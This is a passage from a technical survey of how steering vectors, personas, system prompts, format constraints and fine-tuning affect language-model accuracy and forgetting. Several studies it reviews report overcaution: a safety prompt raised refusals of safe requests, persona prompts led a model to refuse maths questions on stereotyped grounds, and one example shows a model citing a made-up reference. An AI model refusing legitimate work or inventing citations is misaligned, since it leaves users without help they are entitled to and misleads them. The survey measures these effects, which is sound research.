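| | Both | 3.333 | 4.413 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 17.8 points on the 8B model and 12.1 points on the 70B model, relative to the uncontrolled models. The prompt did not lower accuracy on either model, but it also changed behavior much less. It raised the behavior score by 0.20 on the 8B model and 0.02 on the 70B model, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for Auto Steer. Because the prompt barely changed the 70B model's behavior, that model's accuracy with the prompt is little evidence of how much an effective prompt would lower accuracy.

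Auto Steer changed behavior more than the prompt did, but it also did more damage. Sprejer and colleagues used only the tool's default strength, and a weaker setting might have matched the prompt's small behavior change with little or no loss. On the 8B model, combining Auto Steer with the prompt produced more behavior change, higher accuracy and slightly better coherence than Auto Steer alone.

Results also varied widely between requests, which the averages don't show. MMLU answers already scored 4.9 for professional behavior before any control, so steering could add little. Humor scored about 1 before control. When Auto Steer made the 8B model humorous, its accuracy fell to 32.2% and its coherence to 1.4. The request to be educational and accessible lowered accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. Part of this loss came from responses that didn't finish properly,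 because the researchers counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag.

They attribute the damage mainly to the steering method rather than the requested styles, since prompts for the same styles did no harm. That argument is weak because the prompts changed behavior so little. A joke-filled answer might be less accurate even when a prompt produces it. Testing this would require a prompt that makes the model as funny as Auto Steer does.

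### Are SAE features cheaper than dense vectors?

Arad and colleagues come closest to claiming so. After removing features with output scores below 0.1, they report overall AxBench scores for Gemma-2-9B that compete with those of trained methods:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
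| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |

The reported two- to threefold gain from filtering is relative to the scores that AxBench published for SAEs, 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. In the paper's own runs, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The scores for difference of means and ReFT-r1 also come from AxBench. Rerunning the SAE test at layer 31 raised its score from 0.140 to 0.387 before any filtering, so rerunning the other methods might have raised their scores too.

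The filter also drops any concept whose feature scores badly instead of finding a better feature, so the filtered average covers only concepts with a good feature, while the dense methods' averages cover all of them. AxBench's overall score also doesn't show how much capability or fluency each method loses for a given amount of behavior change.

Chalnev and colleagues ran SAE features and dense vectors side by side. They steered the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B toward nine topics, such as weddings, London and anger, and had GPT-4o-mini rate behavior and coherence. For each method, they took the strength with the highest product of the two scores. The third column is SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), their own method:

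| Model | Difference of means | SAE feature | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

On average, the dense vectors scored higher than the plain SAE features. They scored higher on seven of the nine topics in the smaller model, but the SAE features scored higher on five in the larger one. These are also peak combined scores, so they don't compare the methods at the same level of behavior. The researchers plot coherence against behavior as steering strength increases, which is the right comparison, but they don't tabulate matched values.

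None of these comparisons shows that SAE features harm capability or fluency less than dense vectors do at equal behavior change. The side-by-side averages slightly favor dense vectors, but they come from short texts by two related models, and the features had not been screened for their effect on output.

SAE-TS did better by using the SAE to measure what steering does. Chalnev and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with 50,000 different vectors, each at the strength that raised cross-entropy by 0.5, and used the SAE to record which features became more active in the resulting text. From this they fitted a linear formula, $\hat{y} = vM + b$, that predicts the effects $\hat{y}$ of any vector v. To target feature j, they steer with

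$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}$$

The column $M_j$ is the direction with the largest predicted effect on the target. Because every training vector did the same amount of damage, the method favors directions that affect the target more for that amount of damage. The second term counteracts changes that steering tends to cause regardless of which vector is used.

Part of the improvement may come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. The coherence score rose from 0.64 without steering to about 0.71 at mild strengths. Steering with the second term alone had a similar effect, and at higher strengths it put a proper noun in almost every text. The researchers suspect that the judge may rate text with proper nouns as more coherent.

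*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) proposes a more direct repair. The method starts with a difference-of-means vector, subtracts the SAE features that look irrelevant, and adds others with relevant descriptions. It again relies on the feature labels, and also on the SAE decomposing the steering vector correctly. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) argues that such a decomposition can mislead, because a steering vector often points away from some concepts. SAE feature activations can't be negative, so the SAE can't directly represent that part of the vector.

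## What system prompts, personas and format rules cost

The safety system prompt that O'Brien and colleagues gave Phi-3 Mini lowered its MMLU accuracy by only 0.8 points. Other prompts have reduced performance much more. A persona, an instruction that gives the model a role or identity, has cut ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy by more than a third. A format rule can make a model write the answer to a sum before working it out.

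### How a persona can change an unrelated answer

At each position, an attention step gives every token it can read a score s, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Every token in a persona adds a positive term to the softmax denominator in attention, which lowers the weight on all the other tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the terms for the user's question add up to 8 and those for everything else add up to 2. The question then gets 80% of the weight. Adding a persona whose terms total 2.5 reduces that to 64%. Training can limit this loss by teaching a model to give irrelevant tokens very low scores. The persona studies below measure accuracy and don't isolate this effect.

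A persona also changes what text is likely to come next. "You are a lawyer" makes legal vocabulary more likely, which could help with a question about contracts, but an identity can also make stereotypes more likely. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5 with 19 personas based on race, gender, religion, disability and politics. Each persona was tested on 24 datasets, mostly MMLU subjects, and results were averaged over three wordings of the instruction. With the persona of a physically disabled person or a religious person, accuracy was more than 35% lower, in relative terms, than with the persona of "a human", which did about as well as no persona. The personas of a man, a woman and a Caucasian person caused no significant drop.

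Many of the errors were refusals to answer. When the model was given the persona of a physically disabled person, refusals made up 58% of its errors, and some gave the reason that such a person couldn't do mathematics. Yet when the same model was asked directly, it answered that disability doesn't affect mathematical ability. Accuracy also differed on questions that the model did answer. On college mathematics questions that it attempted in both roles, it scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

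One of the three wordings included the instruction to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", so some of the loss may come from following this instruction based on a false idea of what the persona can do. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes barely helped, but changing the persona to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions greatly reduced the gap. The problem was smaller in the newer GPT-4-Turbo, where 42% of the personas tested had a significant drop on at least one dataset, compared with 80% on ChatGPT-3.5.

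### Average effects of expert personas

Engineers more often assign a job or a field of expertise, hoping to improve the answers. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles, from lawyer and ecologist to mother and AI assistant, on nine open models answering 2,410 MMLU questions. No role significantly improved accuracy over a prompt with only the question. Most had no significant effect, and some lowered accuracy. Models scored only 0.4 points higher with roles that matched the subject of the question than with roles that didn't.

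*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found slightly better results for expert personas, which it prompted with lines such as "You are an expert in biology." It tested nine open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks in knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona raised accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. But when Gemma-2-27B played very narrow experts, such as one in Minoan civilization, its accuracy fell on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

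Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, report that stronger models benefit more from expert prompts. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, an English expert prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score from 83.4% to 85.2%. Qwen3-4B's score barely changed, from 75.6% to 75.4%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 53.9% to 52.4%.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy in all five models in their main comparison. These are their MMLU results, where the R1 models are versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1:

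| Model | Default system prompt | Empty system prompt | Expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | – | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 34.4% |

The 22-point drop in Llama 3.1 8B probably isn't all lost knowledge. With the expert persona, the model scored 21.8% on social science questions, below the 25% it would get by guessing, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the form the scoring software required. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested the same model with one-line personas and found no significant harm on at least 78% of tasks. The smaller drops in Qwen2.5 and Mistral are more plausibly losses of accuracy. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, but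 they don't test this directly.

Their personas also affected written answers on MT-Bench, where a judge model graded each answer from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised grades by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. In one example, Mistral 7B was asked how likely two dice are to total at least 3. It correctly counted one outcome of the 36 that falls short when it had no persona, but counted nine when it had a mathematics expert persona.

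### The spread across personas

An average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) includes a measure called sensitivity, which counts the size of each change and ignores its direction. If persona p changes accuracy by $\Delta_p$ from a baseline of $A_0$, then over n personas

$$ \text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p \frac{|\Delta_p|}{A_0}$$

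If the baseline is 80% and one persona adds 4 points while another removes 4, the average effect is 0 but the sensitivity is 5%.

Any rewording of a prompt changes some answers, so different answers across personas don't prove that the personas themselves matter. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) therefore compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*. Answers varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases in all seven models and on all five datasets.

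Effects also vary by subject. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, the expert prompt changed Qwen3-4B's average MMLU score by only 0.2 points, but accuracy rose in 27 subjects and fell in 26. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose in 34 subjects and fell in 14. For some models, the language of the prompt mattered more than the persona. Llama 3 8B scored 33.3% on MMLU with the role instruction in Khmer, 61.8% with it in English and 61.1% with no role.

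Irrelevant details in a prompt can also lower accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues added lines such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", then took the worst result among 12 names or six colors. Accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the most extreme case. The worst name or color made a significant difference on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. Some of this is chance, since the lowest of several scores tends to be low even if the names and colors have no effect. But accuracy also dropped significantly in a regression that included all the names and colors, not just the worst. Larger models were no more robust to these details.

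Users can also lower a model's accuracy by describing themselves. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested six models on five sets of factual questions and found that self-descriptions unrelated to the question usually lowered accuracy. On PubMedQA, the loss was as much as 55% of the original accuracy, though descriptions that fitted the question raised accuracy in almost every model.

Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles and found that their methods for choosing a role for each question, without knowing the answer, did little better than choosing at random. For Qwen2.5 72B, they did worse. Accuracy improved greatly when they used the correct answers to pick the best role for each question. That result is weaker than it looks, because a model guessing among four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 162 tries.

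### Personas in open-ended work

Multiple-choice accuracy leaves out what people usually want from a persona, which is a different kind of answer. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and ran each with and without it. Both versions had the same checkable constraints, such as a word count or a forbidden keyword. A judge model graded the content against a checklist written without reference to the persona. The table gives the change caused by the persona for five of the eight models, in points on a 100-point scale:

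| Model | Strict instruction following | Expert depth | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

With the persona, Qwen, GPT and Gemini gave more expert answers but broke more constraints. Claude and Llama had a similar increase in broken constraints, but their answers became barely more expert. In one example, the task was to write an emergency guideline on heart failure with no commas and a title in a set form. As a cardiologist, the model gave more clinical detail but broke the constraints and cited a made-up reference.

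Ji and colleagues also conclude that personas increase unsupported claims, but the evidence for this is weaker. The score for avoiding such claims changed by between −2.5 and +0.9 points, and rose slightly in two models. Another model played the user for three to five turns and reacted to the replies, so after the first turn the two versions of a conversation could differ in what the user asked as well as in the persona.

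### Putting the answer before the reasoning

A format rule can lower accuracy even if the model follows it perfectly. Suppose a café buys 17 boxes of 24 pastries and sells 39 of them, and a program needs to know how many are left. The program might require JSON, a text format with named fields, in either of these orders:

```
{"answer": 369, "reasoning": "17 × 24 = 408, and 408 − 39 = 369"}

{"reasoning": "17 × 24 = 408, and 408 − 39 = 369", "answer": 369}
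```

When the answer field comes before the reasoning field, the model has to multiply and subtract while computing a single token, or a few if it splits the number. Attention reads only earlier tokens, so the model can't use the reasoning field to work out the answer. If it writes 408 because it left out the subtraction, it may then contradict that answer in its reasoning or make up a justification for it.

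With the reasoning first, the model can do one operation at a time and read the result of each. When it gets to the answer field, 369 is already in the text and only needs copying. As an invented example, suppose a model gets the whole sum right in one go 30% of the time, gets each of the two written steps right 97% of the time and copies correctly 99% of the time. Putting the reasoning first would raise its accuracy from 30% to 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 93%. A strong model would show no difference on an easy sum, and field order matters less for a model that reasons at length before it starts the JSON.

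An ordinary instruction can cause the same problem. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) examines a template that made a model reason in stages. The template failed inside longer production prompts, which the paper attributes to instructions that told the model to state its conclusion first.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A prompt that asks for JSON leaves every token available, so the model may ignore the request or forget a bracket. Constrained decoding enforces the format in software. Before each token, the software works out the set V of tokens that the format allows, sets the probability of all the others to 0, and rescales the rest:

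$$p'(z) = \frac{p(z)}{\sum_{z' \in V} p(z')} \quad \text{for } z \in V$$

Suppose the answer field comes first in the café problem and must contain a number. The model gives a probability of 0.90 to tokens that would begin a sentence of reasoning, 0.06 to "408" and 0.04 to "369". If the prompt only requests the format, the model will probably break it and may then reach the right answer. Constrained decoding blocks those tokens, which raises the probability of "408" to 0.06/0.10, or 0.60. The output is then valid but probably wrong, which *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls "wrong answer, valid schema".

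If the reasoning comes first, the model might give "369" a probability of 0.98 by the time it reaches the answer, so blocking the remaining tokens changes very little. The same software can therefore be harmful or harmless, depending on whether the model was already likely to write something valid.

#### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) compared free text with three ways of getting a structured answer: a JSON mode that enforces the format, an instruction to use the format, and a separate step that converts a free-text answer. The stricter methods did worse on reasoning tasks, and *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* puts the losses at 10% to 30%. Converting afterward scored almost the same as free text. On DDXPlus, a classification task, JSON mode considerably improved the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, perhaps because it stopped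 the model from answering outside the list of options.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed the losses on behalf of .txt, a company that sells tools for structured output. An independent post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, summarizes the objections that the structured prompts were poor, the comparisons were unfair, and the study misused a second language model to extract answers. Such a model can find the intended number in an untidy response, so scores may reflect the extraction as well as the reasoning. The post accepts that these faults explain most of the reported loss in Llama 3 8B, but still argues that structured output can hurt. Kurt's company has a commercial interest, but the objection about unequal prompts is sound, because if the free-text prompt explains the task better, the format isn't the only thing that changed.

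#### Tests on newer models

*The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models with four formats on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. For most combinations of open model, task and format, structured output was less accurate than free text, with or without constrained decoding, so merely requesting a format was enough to lower accuracy. Letting the model reason freely first recovered most of the loss. Recent closed models lost almost no accuracy.

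*Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that constrained decoding consistently beats unconstrained decoding when both use the same prompt and required format. Any loss from requesting the format therefore affects both sides of the comparison. It also found that reasoning inside JSON can do worse than free reasoning. The two papers' conclusions seem opposed, but they are compatible if requesting the format causes the loss and enforcing it then makes some otherwise invalid answers valid.

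Results for small models are worse. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) tested Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and SmolLM3 models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on three reasoning tasks, including GSM8K. Plain constrained decoding gave erratic results and did worse than the alternatives, though the gap was narrower in larger and newer models. The researchers picked tasks on which earlier work had found large losses, so these gaps are probably wider than usual. *The Constraint Tax* suggests that keeping track of brackets and field names takes up a large share of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

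The remedy in *Thinking Before Constraining* is to let the model write freely until it is about to end its response, then enforce the format. This made every output valid and added 5 to 20 tokens. A developer who can't change the decoding software can get much of the benefit by putting the reasoning field first in the format.

### Prompts meant to change behavior

There is less evidence about prompts that ask for brevity or caution than about personas and formats. Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code are one example from a deployed product, but not a clean test. The main drawback of the safety prompt for Phi-3 Mini was that it raised refusals of safe requests, by about as much as it raised refusals of harmful ones.

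A longer persona can reduce accuracy more, as a stronger steering vector does, but in tests by Hu and colleagues most of the loss came with the first few words. They wrote their personas at several lengths. With the subject-expert personas, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% at the shortest length and 66.3% at the longest. A short "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, by 8.9 points, and a long one raised them by 17.7. Because these are different personas, we can't tell from the figures how much knowledge the model lost in return for the extra refusals.

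Other results on changing the persona prompt are mixed. One of the three wordings used by Gupta and colleagues increased the average loss for the physically disabled persona from 40% to 53%. Luz de Araujo and colleagues added rules telling the model to ignore irrelevant details of its persona, which helped models with 70 billion parameters or more and hurt smaller ones. When Zhuang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a fuller description of its role, the loss fell from 9% to 4% in anatomy and from 7% to nothing in college physics. They had picked subjects where the role prompt did badly, so any new wording could have produced some of that recovery.

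To find out what stronger wording makes worse, an engineer has to change only the wording and measure side effects as well as the intended behavior. *R²A* (2026) provides a design for testing caution. It keeps one professional role fixed and rewrites only three principles, on missing information, honesty about feasibility, and doubtful premises. Its tests include mathematics problems with a hidden trap, the original problems without the trap, and harmless requests. The model will miss the traps if the prompt is too weak, and will find fault with the original problems or refuse the harmless requests if it is too strong.

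## What behavioral fine-tuning makes a model forget

Fine-tuning an assistant to answer briefly, instead of prompting it to, can make it worse at French or algebra with no sign of this during training.

### Why the training loss doesn't register the damage

Supervised fine-tuning looks for weights θ that minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where D is the training set of prompts x and desired responses y. Suppose that a weight matrix W receives the activation h while the model reads a training example. One step of training changes the matrix to

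$$W - \varepsilon\, g\, h^{\top}$$

where ε is the step size and g is the direction in which a change in the matrix's output would raise the loss fastest. The model uses the same matrix for other text. For a French sentence with activation h′, the output changes by

$$-\varepsilon\,(h \cdot h')\,g$$

which is zero only if the two activations are orthogonal. If both have length 1 and h · h′ is 0.3, the output for the French sentence moves 30% as far as the output for the training example, in the same direction. That direction was right for shortening an English answer about opening hours, and it would be a coincidence if it also suited French grammar.

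The loss has no term for the French sentence, so later training steps don't correct the error. Two versions of the model can give every brief answer in D the same probability, and so have the same loss, even if one of them can no longer write French. Testing on new examples of brief answers doesn't measure the model's French either. The loss penalizes changes that damage the model's proofs only if the training set contains proofs.

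### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

OpenAI ran into this problem when it turned GPT-3, which only continued text, into an assistant called InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers, trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, and then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In 85% of comparisons, human raters preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3. But PPO training also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, a loss the researchers call an alignment tax.

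Their remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes in updates on ordinary pretraining text. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

Here r is the reward, π is the model in training and π_SFT is the model after fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The β term is a KL penalty that discourages π from moving far from π_SFT on the training prompts. The γ term rewards the model for predicting pretraining text well, so if that text includes French, forgetting French raises the training loss.

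These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | After PPO | After PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

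The pretraining updates recovered most or all of the loss on these tests. Without solved examples in the prompt, they recovered much less on DROP, where GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the PPO-ptx model 15.2. Part of that gap may come from the form of the answers. DROP scores an answer by the words it shares with a short reference answer, so replies in full sentences score lower, and without solved examples the model isn't shown what form to use.

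### LoRA against full fine-tuning

LoRA restricts the change itself. Its low-rank addition to W is a scaled product of two thin matrices, B and A:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where s is a fixed scale. If W is 4096 by 4096 and the rank is 8, then B is 4096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4096. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W, so LoRA trains 0.39% as many. At rank 256 the figure is 12.5%.

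At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so LoRA adds s(a · h)b to the matrix's output. This is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. At rank 8, LoRA adds eight such vectors. It doesn't change the output for activations orthogonal to all eight rows of A, whereas full fine-tuning can change the output for any activation.

However, few real activations will be exactly orthogonal to all eight rows, and training only a few values doesn't limit how large those values can become. Adding a single vector can ruin a model's text if the vector is long enough, as happens with strong steering. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) analyzed a simplified attention model in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* and found signs that forgetting begins abruptly as the size of LoRA's update grows.

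#### Training on code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The training data was either question-and-answer sets of 73 to 103 million tokens or up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. They measured learning with HumanEval (short programming problems) for code and GSM8K for mathematics, and forgetting with the average score on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande (a commonsense reasoning test).

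After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.263 on HumanEval and 0.545 on the forgetting tests. LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.224 and 0.617, so it remembered more but also learned less. To separate the two effects, Biderman and colleagues plotted forgetting against learning for models saved after different amounts of training:

- With code questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less.
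- With mathematics questions and answers, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off.
- With raw mathematical text, the curves overlapped until full fine-tuning reached much higher GSM8K scores without extra forgetting.

So LoRA had a real advantage on code, but on mathematics it forgot less mostly because it learned less. All three forgetting tests use the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, so they could have missed damage to the text the model writes. Full fine-tuning did reduce the variety of the programs the model wrote, and LoRA reduced it less.

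In an experiment closer to behavior training, they fine-tuned the same model on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad collection of conversations and tasks. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on MT-Bench, GSM8K and MMLU, and after six passes through the data it had also forgotten less.

#### When LoRA forgets more

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The two methods reached the same accuracy on each task, but the LoRA-trained models forgot less of the pretraining text.

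They then examined the weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of terms $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$. Each term takes the input's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and adds the result along $u_i$. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the largest existing terms, while LoRA added large new terms, which they call intruder dimensions, with directions unlike any in the original matrix.

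To test whether these terms cause forgetting, the team shrank the largest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, shrinking them to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. When the team shrank original terms of similar size, forgetting increased. The mathematics training had therefore made large changes that contributed little to test accuracy.

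LoRA's advantage also depended on the training setup. At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. It also forgot more when the researchers trained RoBERTa on the six tasks in sequence and merged each LoRA into the weights before starting the next, because every task added its own intruder dimensions. A company that trains for brevity, then tone, then safety could have the same problem if it merges each update before starting the next.

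### Reinforcement learning against supervised training

A question often has many good answers, and supervised training pushes the model toward whichever ones are in the training set. Reinforcement learning instead samples answers from the model and raises the probability of the ones that succeed, so it can get the same result while changing the model less.

Here is an invented example with three possible answers to one question:

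| Answer | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0 |
| B (correct, unfamiliar style) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1 |
| C (wrong) | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Both trained models always answer correctly. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.36, or log(1/0.7), after reinforcement learning and 2.30, or log(1/0.1), after supervised training.

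Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that this difference shows up as forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings each for reinforcement learning and supervised training, and compared the two methods' Pareto frontiers. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, the average score on six unrelated benchmarks stayed almost flat with reinforcement learning and fell with supervised training. The gap between the methods was largest in mathematics.

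To see why, they compared four training methods on the chemistry task. One method samples answers from the model itself and runs ordinary supervised training on the correct ones. It caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used both good and bad answers from outside sources caused as much as supervised training. Training on the model's own answers therefore reduced forgetting, and an engineer can do this without a reinforcement learning algorithm. To make an assistant briefer, the engineer would sample many of its answers and train it on the ones that are both short and good.

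#### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues propose a general law, in which forgetting depends on the average KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

In a small image-classification network, a curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, which is another reason not to judge a LoRA by its size. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%. The paper proves a slightly different claim, which uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, as in the three-answer example. It shows that under certain conditions, reinforcement learning finds the successful policy that minimizes this divergence.

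Later tests support the ranking of the methods better than they support the law. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that training on the model's own outputs reduces forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained the same Qwen model on science questions and found that reinforcement learning left more of the model's internal circuits intact, but the model learned the task more slowly.

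*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) taught new facts to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B with several methods. On one dataset, a larger KL divergence went with more forgetting, as the law predicts. On the other, the correlation was often negative, though each correlation rests on only six results. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that KL divergence tracked forgetting in models trained with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights, but not in models trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in *RL's Razor*. The GRPO models' old-task performance was stable, so there was little forgetting to predict. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the law to derive results about another training method.

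*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that one form of reinforcement learning objective preserves old behavior, but that objective's target distribution already includes the old behavior. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that comparisons between training objectives also depend on the target.

InstructGPT suggests that the ranking may not hold for behavior training. Its PPO stage came after supervised training and had a KL penalty, yet it lowered the SQuADv2 score by another 14 points. The reward may explain the difference. *RL's Razor* rewarded correct answers, which the model already gave some of the time, while InstructGPT's reward came from a learned model of human preferences, which can keep rewarding changes in style long after the answers are correct.

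### Safety training of reasoning models

A behavior such as caution or brevity is supposed to affect answers on every subject, whereas training on code teaches a skill that matters mainly when the user asks for code. Even a small training set for a behavior might therefore change a model broadly.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Safety Tax*) measured this in three 32-billion-parameter models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. All three were built from the same Qwen model but with different reasoning training. The researchers fully fine-tuned each one with five passes through 1,000 examples of safe responses to harmful requests. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which pairs each request with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning.

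The table gives the share of 1,000 harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Measure | Before safety training | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| | GPQA | 58.59% | 35.35% | 51.52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Harmful answers | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
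| | GPQA | 55.56% | 40.40% | 54.55% |
| LIMO-32B | Harmful answers | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| | GPQA | 49.49% | 34.85% | 41.41% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered GPQA accuracy by 15 to 23 points. In s1.1-32B, it also cut accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 91.6% to 48.8%. The average over three reasoning tests fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the Qwen model scored before any reasoning training.

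I doubt that training on 1,000 refusals erased that much mathematics. The DirectRefusal examples also teach the model to think briefly, and a model that thinks briefly about a competition problem will often get it wrong. If that is the cause, the model may still have the knowledge but no longer use it. Comparing the length of its reasoning on mathematics problems before and after safety training would help settle this.

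SafeChain did less damage but also changed behavior less, so the table doesn't show which dataset would do less damage at the same level of safety. Results from partway through training could have allowed that comparison, but Huang and colleagues didn't report them. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA with SafeChain and became no safer, so not every result fits the trade-off they describe between safety and reasoning.

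Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's capability score by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they resembled the fine-tuned model's own writing. This fits the idea that training on a model's own answers harms its capabilities less, although the model's safety also improved by only 9 points.

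Their experiments used supervised training on safety data alone, which is close to a worst case. According to its developers, DeepSeek-R1 itself had a second stage of reinforcement learning that trained safety and reasoning together. *SAVeR²* (2026) similarly proposes safety training with a short supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples.

### What each remedy gives up

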